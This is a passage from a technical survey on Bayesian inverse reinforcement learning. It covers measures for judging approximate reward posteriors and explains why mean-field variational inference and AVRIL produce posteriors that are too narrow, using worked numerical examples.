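The approximate 90% interval in the example runs from $-1.645k$ to $1.645k$, and the true reward follows a standard Gaussian, so the coverage is

$$2\,\Phi(1.645\,k)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At $k=0.5$ this is 59%. The formula also works backwards: if an unbiased Gaussian approximation covers 80%, then $k$ is about 0.78, so it is 22% too narrow. If the approximation is biased as well, some of the shortfall comes from the bias and the formula overstates how narrow it is.

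Talts and colleagues developed a more complete version of the coverage test, called simulation-based calibration. For reward posteriors it works as follows:

1. Draw a true reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations by an expert with this reward.
3. Run the approximate method on the demonstrations and draw, say, 100 samples from its posterior.
4. Choose one number to check, such as the reward of a particular square, and count how many of the 100 samples fall below its true value.
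5. Repeat this many times and plot a histogram of the counts.

If the posterior is exact, every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A posterior that is too narrow often misses the true value altogether, so the counts pile up at both ends in a U shape. One that is too wide produces a hump in the middle, and a bias tilts the histogram to one side. Correlated MCMC samples also cause spikes at the ends, so they have to be thinned first.

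Talts and colleagues applied the test to a common variational method on a simple linear regression, using 10,000 simulated datasets. The histogram for the slope was strongly lopsided, while the one for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was flat. A drawback of the test is that the method has to run on every simulated dataset. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that the test amounts to checking the coverage of intervals of many widths at once.

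The prior passes standard simulation-based calibration, just as it passes a coverage test, because the true rewards are drawn from it. It also passes when the test uses any quantity that depends only on the reward. Bajgar and colleagues also check intervals for the expert's action probabilities, but the prior would pass that check too because the reward determines these probabilities.

Modrák and colleagues solve the problem by checking quantities that also depend on the data, and they find the likelihood of the data especially useful. Suppose the expert in the two-action example picks action 1 all three times. The true reward then gives these choices a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior does about 80% of the time, whereas it would beat a draw from the exact posterior 50% of the time. A histogram of likelihood ranks would therefore reveal that a method had ignored the demonstrations.

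Averages can also hide errors that cancel. If a method's posteriors are half as wide as they should be on a fifth of the squares and 1.4 times as wide as they should be on the rest, the overall coverage of its 90% intervals is still almost exactly 90%. This could easily happen on a board where the expert visits only some of the squares, so it is worth reporting coverage separately for visited and unvisited squares.

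Even exact Bayesian inference guarantees coverage only on average over the prior, and generally not for each particular true value, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes. A user with one set of demonstrations can use the variant of simulation-based calibration proposed in *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025), which checks the computation conditional on the observed data.

### Concentration around the true reward

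Some comparisons treat a posterior as better the more tightly it clusters around the true reward. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, use this standard on a 2×2 grid where three squares have a reward of 0 and one has a reward of 1. Their method, KD-BIRL, estimates the likelihood using demonstrations from other tasks whose rewards are known. They plot its posterior for each square next to those of the original Bayesian sampler and two versions of AVRIL, and conclude that KD-BIRL does best because its samples are the most concentrated around the true values. The original sampler's samples are also close to the true values but more spread out.

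By this standard, the ideal posterior is a spike at the true reward, however little information the demonstrations contain. But if the exact posterior is wide, a method that produces a much narrower one is overconfident, even when it happens to be centred in the right place. In the Gaussian example, if the true reward is 0, the approximation with $k=0.5$ has twice the density of the exact posterior there, so it would score better than the exact posterior.

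Some spread is reasonable on the 2×2 grid, because an optimal expert who heads for the rewarding square would behave the same way if the other three squares had a reward of 0.2 instead of 0. Mandyam and colleagues define rewards that lead to the same behaviour as equivalent. They prove that the posterior converges to the whole set of equivalent rewards, which need not be a single point.

KD-BIRL's posterior may still be more accurate, since it uses a different likelihood and more data, but the plots don't show whether it is. An exact reference posterior would have been easy to compute. With 50 grid points for each of the four unknown rewards, there are 6.25 million reward functions to evaluate, and each requires solving a planning problem with only four states.

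### Predicted policies, regret and CVaR

The remaining measures concern behaviour. To apply them to the example, suppose $r$ is the reward for one action and the only alternative has a known reward of −1.

Total variation compares the actions that two posteriors predict. Each posterior implies a predicted policy, which is the expert's action probabilities averaged over the posterior. In a given state, the total variation distance between two such policies is

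$$\frac12\sum_a \big|\pi_q(a|s)-\pi_p(a|s)\big|,$$

and a comparison usually averages it over states. With $\beta=2$, the exact posterior predicts that the expert takes the first action 77.5% of the time, and the approximation with $k=0.5$ predicts 84.5%. The distance is 0.07. But if the alternative has a reward of 0, both predict 50% and the distance is zero, although one posterior is still twice as wide as the other. A prediction of 50% can mean that the two actions are surely about equal, or that one is much better and nobody knows which.

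Regret is the return that an agent loses by following its policy $\pi$ instead of the best policy $\pi^*$ for the true reward $r^*$:

$$J_{r^*}(\pi^*)-J_{r^*}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Computing it requires the true reward and a solution to the planning problem. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the first action under either posterior, because both have a mean of 0 and the alternative has a reward of −1. Its expected regret is 0.08 in both cases, so regret doesn't register the error in the width at all.

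Mandyam and colleagues use regret differently, in a measure called expected value difference. They draw single reward functions from the posterior, find the best policy for each, and average the regret of these policies. Overconfident posteriors score better on this measure. In the example, it is 0.24 for the exact posterior and 0.11 for the approximation with $k=0.5$, and it would be lowest, at 0.08, for a posterior collapsed to its mean. This is because a draw from a wide posterior is more often below −1, which leads the agent to choose the worse action. A low expected value difference is therefore evidence that a typical reward sample is good, but little evidence that the uncertainty is right.

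Regret also depends on the environment where one measures it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned the order A, C, B still goes to A and has no regret. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a set fraction of cases with the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. For a reward posterior, the 10% CVaR of a policy is the average of the lowest 10% of its returns under the sampled reward functions. For the first action in the example, the 10% CVaR is −1.75 under the exact posterior and −0.88 under the approximation. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore takes the safe alternative under the exact posterior and the uncertain action under the approximate one, which is the clearest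 difference in behaviour in the example.

Bajgar and colleagues compute the CVaR of every method's policy under the same reference posterior. This is important because, if each method's own posterior were used instead, the approximation would give −0.88 for an action whose CVaR is really −1.75, and the overconfident method would look safer.

### Differences that no choice depends on

Distances between rewards can include differences that don't affect behaviour. Potential shaping, introduced earlier, is the main source of such differences.

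In the two-action example, the corresponding direction is the sum $s$ of the two rewards. The earlier approximation that gave $s$ a variance of 0.2 instead of 2 has a joint Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.55 and a $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ of 0.70. Both values are larger than those for the single reward with $k=0.5$, even though the error does not affect the choice between the two actions.

How much shaping matters depends on the form of the reward. On the boards in the QVIRL comparison, the reward depends only on the square, and most shaping would make it depend on more than that. On a connected board, the only shaping that avoids this raises the reward of every terminal square by the same amount and that of every other square by a tenth as much (with $\gamma=0.9$). Shaping can therefore change the reward in only one direction out of 64, so it probably has little effect on the average distances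 there. When each action has a separate reward, shaping can change the reward in as many independent directions as there are states.

CVaR can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose we add the same unknown amount, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, to the returns of both actions in the last example. Under the exact posterior, the CVaR of the first action becomes −2.48 and that of the alternative −2.75. The cautious agent now prefers the uncertain action, although its choice doesn't affect the shared amount. Computing the CVaR of regret instead of return would remove this effect, because the shared amount cancels.

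Gleave and colleagues propose a distance between reward functions, called EPIC, that removes shaping. It first converts each reward function to a standard form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving $s$, it lowers the average of $R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, and the two changes cancel. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of moves. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ignores the scale of the rewards and lies between 0 and 1.

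Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC on a 3×3 grid. Two reward functions, one with rewards in only a few places and one with rewards almost everywhere, have a distance of 0 because they differ only by shaping and scale. Two others have a distance of 0.27 even though they lead to the same optimal policy when moves are reliable. One of these contains a cliff, so the difference matters once the agent can slip, but regret measured on the reliable grid would not show it.

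EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it can evaluate rewards on transitions that never happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that learned rewards are often inaccurate on such transitions, and they propose a version of EPIC that uses the transition probabilities.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also remove S'-redistribution, the other change that leaves behaviour unaffected. They prove that their distances bound the worst-case regret, relative to the range of possible returns, from above and below, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random problems with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

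In continuous problems, noise can make the estimated distances between rewards very inaccurate. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is zero. The five rewards they compared still ranked in the expected order.

EPIC and STARC compare single reward functions, so comparing posteriors takes an extra step. One could standardise every sample from both posteriors and then compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. For Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the standardisation would be better if it removed shaping but kept scale. Doubling all rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, but it makes a Boltzmann-rational expert more likely to choose optimal actions, so the demonstrations carry information about scale. Scale also matters to an agent that weighs an uncertain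 reward against a known one.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the approximation miss rewards that the exact posterior allows? | $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ | Reference samples and the approximate density | The tails can dominate it |
| Does it allow rewards that the exact posterior rules out? | $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ | The exact density, up to a constant for rankings | Mild on posteriors that are too narrow |
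| How far apart are the two posteriors, in units of reward? | Wasserstein-1 | Samples from both | Mixes errors in the mean and the width |
| How well does it predict the true reward? | Log density | Many true rewards and the approximate density | The prior can score nearly as well |
| Are its intervals too narrow or too wide? | Coverage, simulation-based calibration | Many true rewards drawn from the prior | The prior passes, unless the check uses the data |
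| Does it predict the same actions? | Total variation between policies | Reference predictions | Ignores uncertainty that averages out |
| What does an agent lose if it maximises expected return? | Regret | The true reward and planning | Can ignore the width, and covers one environment |
| How well does a cautious agent do in bad cases? | CVaR under the reference posterior | Many reference samples and planning | Includes uncertainty that no choice affects |
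| Do two reward functions rank policies alike? | STARC (EPIC if the transitions are unknown) | Two single reward functions | Ignores scale, and needs adapting to posteriors |

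## Why does variational inference tend to give posteriors that are too narrow?

Variational inference usually searches a simple family of distributions for the member $q$ with the smallest reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$, where $p$ is the exact reward posterior. If the family contains $p$, the best $q$ is exact. Usually it doesn't, so every member has some error, and the divergence determines which errors are penalised least. The reverse KL is usually smaller for a $q$ that misses some of the posterior's probability than for one that puts probability where the posterior has very little.

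### What the optimiser maximises

Substituting Bayes' rule for $p$ separates the unknown constant $p(D)$ from the rest of the reverse KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(r)-\log p(D|r)-\log p(r)\big]+\log p(D).$$

Rearranging gives

$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D|r)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\Vert p(r)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p).$$

The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. The reverse KL is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds $\log p(D)$, the log of the "evidence", which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. The ELBO's first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and its second keeps $q$ close to the prior.

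Maximising the ELBO requires only draws from $q$ and the posterior density without its normalising constant (*Approximate Reverse-KL Transports for Reversible Jump MCMC*, 2025).

### One peak out of two

The reverse KL averages $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$. This log ratio is huge wherever $q$ puts probability but $p$ has almost none. Draws never land where $q$ has no probability, so missing part of $p$ increases the divergence only indirectly. Because $q$ has to add up to 1, it must then be denser than $p$ in the places it does cover.

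Suppose the exact posterior over a single reward has two equally large peaks at −4 and 4, each a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. We can compare two approximations: a Gaussian centered on one peak, and a wide Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the exact posterior.

| Approximation | Mean, variance | $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one peak | 4, 1 | 0.69 | 15.3 |
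| Across both peaks | 0, 17 | 2.10 | 0.72 |

The reverse KL is lower for a Gaussian that fits one peak than for a wide Gaussian that covers both, even though the single-peak fit misses half of the probability and has a variance of 1 instead of 17. Missing the other peak adds only $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the divergence, however far apart the peaks are. The wide Gaussian has a higher divergence because much of it lies in the gap between the peaks. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, point out that the variance can therefore be too small by an arbitrarily large factor. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this kind of collapse as hard to detect with the reverse KL.

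Allowing more flexible shapes does not always solve the problem. A mean-field approximation treats the rewards as independent but can give each one any distribution, including one with two peaks. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) proves that it still collapses onto one peak if the exact posterior's two peaks are far enough apart in at least two coordinates. Suppose the exact posterior for two rewards has peaks at (−3, −3) and (3, 3). If the approximation gives each reward both values, independence forces it to put probability on (−3, 3) and (3, −3) as well, where the exact posterior has almost none. Variational inference penalises this heavily, so the optimiser keeps only one peak. In the paper's experiment with these positions and unit variances, the peak it kept depended on where the optimisation started.

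### Do reward posteriors have separate peaks?

Having two explanations for the same behaviour does not necessarily mean that the reward posterior has two peaks, even though the exit square, which may be either attractive or just an escape, seems like an obvious case. Ramachandran and Amir thought that reward posteriors typically do have multiple peaks.

In the earlier one-state problem, staying gives a reward of $r_1$, and leaving gives $r_2$ and ends the episode, with $\gamma=0.9$. As long as leaving is optimal, its Q-value is $r_2$ and that of staying is $r_1+0.9r_2$. The likelihood depends only on the difference, $0.1r_2-r_1$. This difference is 0.5 for both an attractive exit ($r_2=5$, $r_1=0$) and an escape from an unpleasant state ($r_2=0$, $r_1=-0.5$), as well as for every point on the straight line between them. The two explanations therefore lie on a single ridge of the posterior,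 since a Gaussian prior doesn't create a dip in density between them.

More generally, with a Boltzmann likelihood and a Gaussian prior, rewards that imply the same optimal policy in every state can't be separate peaks of the posterior. The rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, and on that set the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards. The log likelihood is concave in the Q-values and the log prior is concave in the rewards, so the log posterior is concave on the set and has at most one peak there.

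The posterior can have separate peaks for explanations that imply different policies. Suppose an expert can take a known reward or walk to a fork and collect either $r_A$ or $r_B$, and the demonstrations end before the expert reaches the fork. Let the unknown rewards have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, let $\beta=2$, and ignore discounting. The expert walks towards the fork three times. Either $r_A$ or $r_B$ is probably high, but it would be a coincidence if both were, so the posterior has two peaks. If the known reward is 0, the peaks are hardly separate, because the density only falls to 75% of its peak value along the highest path between them. If the known reward is 3, it falls to 3%, and a single Gaussian may well fit only one of the peaks.

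There is little published evidence on whether these posteriors have separate peaks. Bajgar and colleagues describe skewed distributions but no separate peaks on their nine-square boards. Those boards are the easy case because they had Gaussian priors and demonstrations that headed for the exit. Separate peaks are probably more common on the 64-square boards, where a five-step demonstration can end before it is clear where the expert was going.

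*Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports reward parameters that were far apart but explained 50 demonstrations equally well, on a 6×6 board where an expert collects coins. This doesn't show that the posterior has separate peaks, because two distant points can have equal likelihoods without a valley between them. The paper's reward is also a nonlinear function of its parameters, so a single peak over rewards could become several over parameters.

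An approximation that ignores correlations is too narrow even when the exact posterior has only one peak. With Gaussian priors and one unknown reward per state, missed peaks are probably not the main cause of narrow posteriors.

### What independence does to the variances

Let the exact posterior be a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $\Lambda=\Sigma^{-1}$ be its precision matrix. The mean-field approximation is a Gaussian with mean $\nu$ and a separate variance $\psi_i$ for each reward, with no correlations. Its reverse KL is

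$$\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)=\tfrac12\Big[\sum_i\big(\psi_i\Lambda_{ii}-\log\psi_i\big)+(\nu-\mu)^\top\Lambda(\nu-\mu)\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

The last term in the brackets is smallest at $\nu=\mu$, so the fitted mean is exact. Setting the derivative with respect to $\psi_i$ to zero gives $\Lambda_{ii}-1/\psi_i=0$, and so

$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}.$$

Turner and Sahani (2011) gave an early statement of this result in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*. Margossian and Saul prove that no fitted variance exceeds the corresponding true variance, and that at least one is strictly smaller whenever the exact posterior has any correlations.

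For a Gaussian, $1/\Lambda_{ii}$ is the variance that would remain in reward $i$ if all the other rewards were known. Mean-field inference uses this as the variance of reward $i$ even though the other rewards are unknown.

For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, the diagonal entries of the precision matrix are $1/(\sigma_i^2(1-\rho^2))$, so

$$\psi_i=\sigma_i^2\,(1-\rho^2).$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the fitted variance is 19% of the true variance. The fitted standard deviation is therefore 44% of the true one, and a nominal 90% interval contains the true reward only 53% of the time.

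More rewards make things worse, up to a limit. If every pair among $n$ rewards has the same correlation $\varepsilon$, Margossian and Saul's formula is

$$\psi_i=\sigma_i^2\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1+(n-1)\varepsilon)}{1+(n-2)\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, each fitted variance is 75% of its exact value for two rewards and 51% for 64. With 64 rewards, the reverse KL is only about 1.6 in total, or 0.025 per reward, so the objective barely penalizes losing about half of every variance.

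AVRIL is a mean-field method in this sense, since it fits a separate mean and variance for the reward in each state. Its posteriors are also narrow because it uses a single estimate of the Q-values.

### Overconfident about rewards, underconfident about actions

Each fitted variance is too small, but the approximation isn't too narrow in every direction. In the two-action example, where the expert picked action 1 three times, each reward had a variance of 0.70 under the exact posterior, and the two rewards had a correlation of 0.44. If the target is a Gaussian with the exact mean and covariance, the formula gives a fitted variance of $0.70\times(1-0.44^2)\approx0.56$ for each reward.

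The approximation treats the two rewards as independent, so their sum and difference have the same variance, $0.56+0.56\approx1.12$. The exact variances are 2 for the sum and 0.78 for the difference, so the approximation understates the uncertainty in the sum and overstates it in the difference.

| Distribution | Variance of each reward | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference | Chance that action 2 is better |
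|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.70 | 2 | 0.78 | 3% |
| Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | 0.70 | 2 | 0.78 | 5% |
| Independent, reverse KL | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 9% |
| Independent, Rényi ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.62 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 10% |
| Independent, forward KL | 0.70 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 11% |

The fit understates the uncertainty about each action's value but overstates the uncertainty about which action to take. About two of the six percentage points between 3% and 9% come from replacing the skewed posterior with a Gaussian, and the rest come from dropping the correlation.

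The last two rows use other divergences. The Rényi divergence approaches the reverse KL at one end of its parameter range, $0 < \alpha < 1$, and the forward KL at the other. Forward KL matches each reward's variance exactly but makes the difference even less accurate. No divergence avoids such trade-offs. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that if the target has correlations, an independent approximation can match at most one of three things: the variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the distribution's volume. Reverse KL matches the precisions and forward KL the variances. The Rényi divergence with $\alpha=0.5$ happens to match the determinant in this example.

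### When the exact posterior isn't Gaussian

The proof requires a Gaussian target, and real posteriors are at best approximately Gaussian. In the two-action example, fitting the mean-field approximation to the exact, skewed posterior gives slightly different numbers. Each variance is about 0.52, and the chance that action 2 is better is about 7%. The fitted mean of the difference is also slightly off, at 1.53 instead of 1.43.

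Margossian and Saul tested a standard mean-field method on five posteriors from applied statistics, with 16,000 MCMC draws as the reference for each. The ratio of true to fitted variance was above 1 on average in all five models, but some fitted variances were too large, for instance in a model of eight schools. So variational inference has a strong tendency to make the posteriors of individual rewards too narrow, but it doesn't always do so.

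Variational inference usually estimates the posterior mean more reliably than the spread. *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (2025) cites empirical and theoretical work in which reverse KL recovers the mean, along with many negative results about uncertainty. It proves guarantees for targets with certain symmetries, and *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) shows more generally which statistics are recovered under a given symmetry. A skewed reward posterior lacks the symmetry that would guarantee recovery of its mean, although in the two-action example the mean's error of 0.1 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.88.

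### Remedies and their costs

A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix fixes the independence error. In the two-action example, the best such fit to the exact posterior gives the sum its correct variance of 2, but it gives the difference a variance of 0.69 instead of 0.78, and action 2 a 4% chance of being better. The remaining error comes from ignoring the skew.

A full covariance matrix for a board with 64 rewards has 2,080 distinct entries, compared with 64 for the variances alone, and a separate reward for each of five actions raises the total to 51,360. QVIRL models the covariance between Q-values and uses a neural network to keep the size manageable.

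A change of coordinates can sometimes achieve the same thing. The exact posterior in the two-action example has no correlation between the sum and the difference, so a mean-field approximation in those coordinates loses nothing by assuming independence. Sheng and colleagues propose a method that searches for a good rotation of the coordinates along with the approximation itself. They tested it on two posteriors, each with two symmetric peaks that should each hold 50% of the probability. Ordinary mean-field inference gave one peak 0% in all five runs on both problems. With the rotation, the peak given less probability got an average of 27% on one problem and 30% on the other. The optimisation can get stuck, so Sheng and colleagues recommend several random starts. They leave a general remedy for more than two peaks to future work.

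Richer families include mixtures of Gaussians and normalising flows, which pass simple random draws through a chain of invertible functions to produce complicated shapes. These families can represent skew and several peaks, but fitting them with the reverse KL doesn't guarantee that they will. In *High-dimensional inference for the γ-ray sky with differentiable programming* (2026), a flow sometimes missed complicated shapes that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found, especially when the true value lay in a secondary peak. Attempted fixes included a more expressive flow, a Rényi divergence and a starting distribution with heavier tails. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo may also have had some trouble finding all the peaks, so it was an imperfect reference.

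Changing the divergence directly counters the preference for narrow fits. For independent Gaussian fits to a Gaussian target, Margossian and colleagues prove that the fitted variances grow from the reverse KL through the Rényi divergences to the forward KL. But minimizing the forward KL requires draws from the exact posterior. A Rényi divergence requires only draws from $q$, but it averages the weights $(p/q)^\alpha$, and with many rewards a few draws can dominate that average. No single $\alpha$ is best, because the value that preserves the determinant of the covariance depends on the number of rewards and their correlations.

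Score-based divergences, which compare gradients of the log densities, are even riskier. In three dimensions, if all the rewards are correlated and at least one correlation is strong enough, the fitted variance of a reward can collapse to zero or grow to infinity, depending on the direction of the divergence.

The reverse KL can still be a good choice. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) compares it with objectives based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which combines both directions of the KL, on problems with a known Gaussian posterior. When the posterior was well conditioned, meaning that its widths in different directions were not too unequal, the reverse KL was the most accurate overall, and its largest error in any direction was 4.17%. On an ill-conditioned problem, its variance in the direction with the least information settled at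 about 0.23, which is wider than the correct value of 0.20. Reward posteriors are more likely to resemble the ill-conditioned case, because a clear choice by the expert makes some directions very narrow while others keep the full width of the prior.

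## How does AVRIL's single Q-function distort its reward posterior?

Like other mean-field methods, AVRIL ignores the correlations between rewards, which usually makes the distribution of each reward somewhat too narrow. It also uses a single estimate of the Q-values instead of a distribution over them, which can distort the posterior much more. The width of AVRIL's reward posterior depends mainly on a tuning constant and hardly at all on the number of demonstrations. Depending on the constant, the posterior can collapse to a point or stay close to the prior.

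### The objective, term by term

AVRIL trains two neural networks together. The reward network takes a state and outputs the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian distribution $q_\phi$ over the reward there. The Q-network outputs a Q-value $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for each action. For every demonstrated step, in which the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then $a'$ in $s'$, Chan and van der Schaar add up three terms and maximise the total:

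$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')}\Big[\underbrace{\log\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}}}_{\text{action likelihood}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi\Vert p)}_{\text{distance from prior}}+\underbrace{\lambda\log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)}_{\text{consistency}}\Big]$$

The action likelihood is the Boltzmann probability of the expert's action, computed from the Q-network. On its own, it would train the Q-network as a classifier that predicts the expert's actions, which is called behavioural cloning. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same objective to language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Cai, Yuan and colleagues point out that the likelihood term is then identical to supervised fine-tuning.

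The KL term keeps the reward distribution near the prior $p$. For a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$, which is smallest when $q_\phi$ equals the prior.

The consistency term connects the two networks. By the Bellman equation, the Q-network implies a reward for each step, equal to that step's Q-value minus the discounted Q-value of the next step. The term is the constant $\lambda$ times the log density that the reward network assigns to this implied reward.

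In a true ELBO, the likelihood term is the log likelihood averaged over rewards drawn from $q_\phi$. If $q_\phi$ is too wide, many of these rewards make the demonstrations unlikely and the average falls, which is how the data narrow the posterior. But computing the average requires solving the planning problem for each sampled reward to get its Q-values. AVRIL avoids this by using the Q-network's values, which don't depend on the sampled reward. As a result, neither $\mu$ nor $\sigma^2$ appears in the likelihood, and the demonstrations can influence the reward distribution only through the consistency term. With $\lambda=0$, the best reward distribution would be the prior, regardless of the demonstrations.

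Chan and van der Schaar call it "theoretically suspect" to train one Q-function alongside a distribution of rewards, because each Q-function belongs to a single reward function. If the reward distribution had to agree exactly with one Q-function, it would have zero width. They therefore require only that the reward implied by the Q-function be sufficiently likely under $q_\phi$. This still favours narrow distributions. Even when the two networks agree perfectly, the implied reward is at the Gaussian's centre, where the density is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the consistency term rises as $\sigma$ shrinks.

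### What determines the variance

Bajgar and colleagues explain in their QVIRL paper that AVRIL's reward posterior is narrower than the exact one because AVRIL ties it to one Q-function and so to one policy, while the exact posterior allows for uncertainty about which policy is optimal. Neither they nor Chan and van der Schaar calculate the resulting variance, but it follows from AVRIL's objective in a few lines.

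Take one state, and let the prior on its reward have mean 0 and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Let $e$ be the disagreement between the two networks, which is the implied reward minus $\mu$. The parts of the objective that contain $\sigma$ are then

$$\underbrace{\ln\sigma-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma_0^2}}_{\text{from the KL term}}\;\underbrace{-\lambda\ln\sigma-\frac{\lambda e^2}{2\sigma^2}}_{\text{from the consistency term}}.$$

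If the networks agree, $e=0$ and the last part vanishes. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives $(1-\lambda)/\sigma=\sigma/\sigma_0^2$, and so

$$\sigma^2=(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_0^2.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, AVRIL keeps 90% of the prior variance, and with $\lambda=0.9$ it keeps 10%. At $\lambda=1$ the best variance is zero. Above 1, the objective has no maximum because it rises without limit as the variance shrinks.

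The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this formula. Copying every demonstration a hundred times would multiply every term in AVRIL's objective by a hundred and leave the best parameters unchanged. In the exact posterior, the copies would count as new evidence, so it would become narrower in every direction that the demonstrations inform. They differ because AVRIL's objective includes the distance from the prior again for every demonstrated step, whereas Bayes' rule includes the prior once.

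The mean is also distorted. For a given implied reward, the best $\mu$ lies between that reward and the prior mean. When the implied reward is small compared with $\sigma_0$, this $\mu$ is close to $\lambda$ times the implied reward. A small $\lambda$ therefore leaves both the mean and the variance near their prior values.

Chan and van der Schaar show that the KL term penalises the squared size of the implied reward, which pushes that reward towards zero. But their proof assumes that the consistency constraint holds and then drops the consistency term, the only part of the objective that can push the variance below the prior's.

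### Adding the transition probabilities

Chan and van der Schaar designed AVRIL for offline use, where the learner has only logged demonstrations and doesn't know the transition probabilities. AVRIL evaluates all three terms only on demonstrated steps. If each state has its own mean and variance, a state the expert never visits keeps its initial values, which need not match the prior.

ValueWalk uses the transition probabilities in its gridworld tests, so Bajgar and colleagues also built a dynamics-aware version of AVRIL for a fairer comparison. It computes the implied reward for every state and action as

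$$Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a')\Big],$$

and it evaluates the KL term across the whole board. Now all states receive updates, and extra demonstrations add only to the likelihood. But the likelihood still doesn't contain the reward distribution's parameters, so extra demonstrations can change the variance only indirectly, by changing how much the two networks disagree.

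The dynamics-aware version can also collapse at a much smaller $\lambda$. If the reward depends only on the state, each state has one reward distribution but one implied reward per action. With $k$ consistency terms for every KL term, $k\lambda$ takes the place of $\lambda$, and the full solution is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\left[(1-k\lambda)+\sqrt{(1-k\lambda)^2+\frac{4k\lambda\,e^2}{\sigma_0^2}}\,\right],$$

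where $e^2$ is now the average squared disagreement over the $k$ terms. With five actions, the collapse begins at $\lambda=0.2$ instead of 1.

Disagreement between the two networks widens the distribution. When $k\lambda$ is well above 1, $\sigma$ is roughly proportional to $e$, so the reported uncertainty measures how much the networks disagree and has little to do with how much the demonstrations constrain the reward.

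### The two-action example again

In the earlier example, where the expert picked action 1 three times, each action has its own reward, so there is one consistency term for each KL term. Maximising the dynamics-aware objective numerically gives these results:

| | Mean of $r_1$ | Variance of $r_1$ | Variance of the difference | Chance that action 2 is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 3% |
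| AVRIL, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 45% |
| AVRIL, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 28% |
| AVRIL, $\lambda=0.9$ | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 3% |
| AVRIL, $\lambda=1$ | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

No value of $\lambda$ makes all three quantities correct. At some value between 0.4 and 0.5, the variance of each reward is correct, but the variance of their difference is about 1.4 instead of 0.78. At 0.9, the chance that action 2 is better happens to be correct, but the variance of each reward is a fifth of its correct value.

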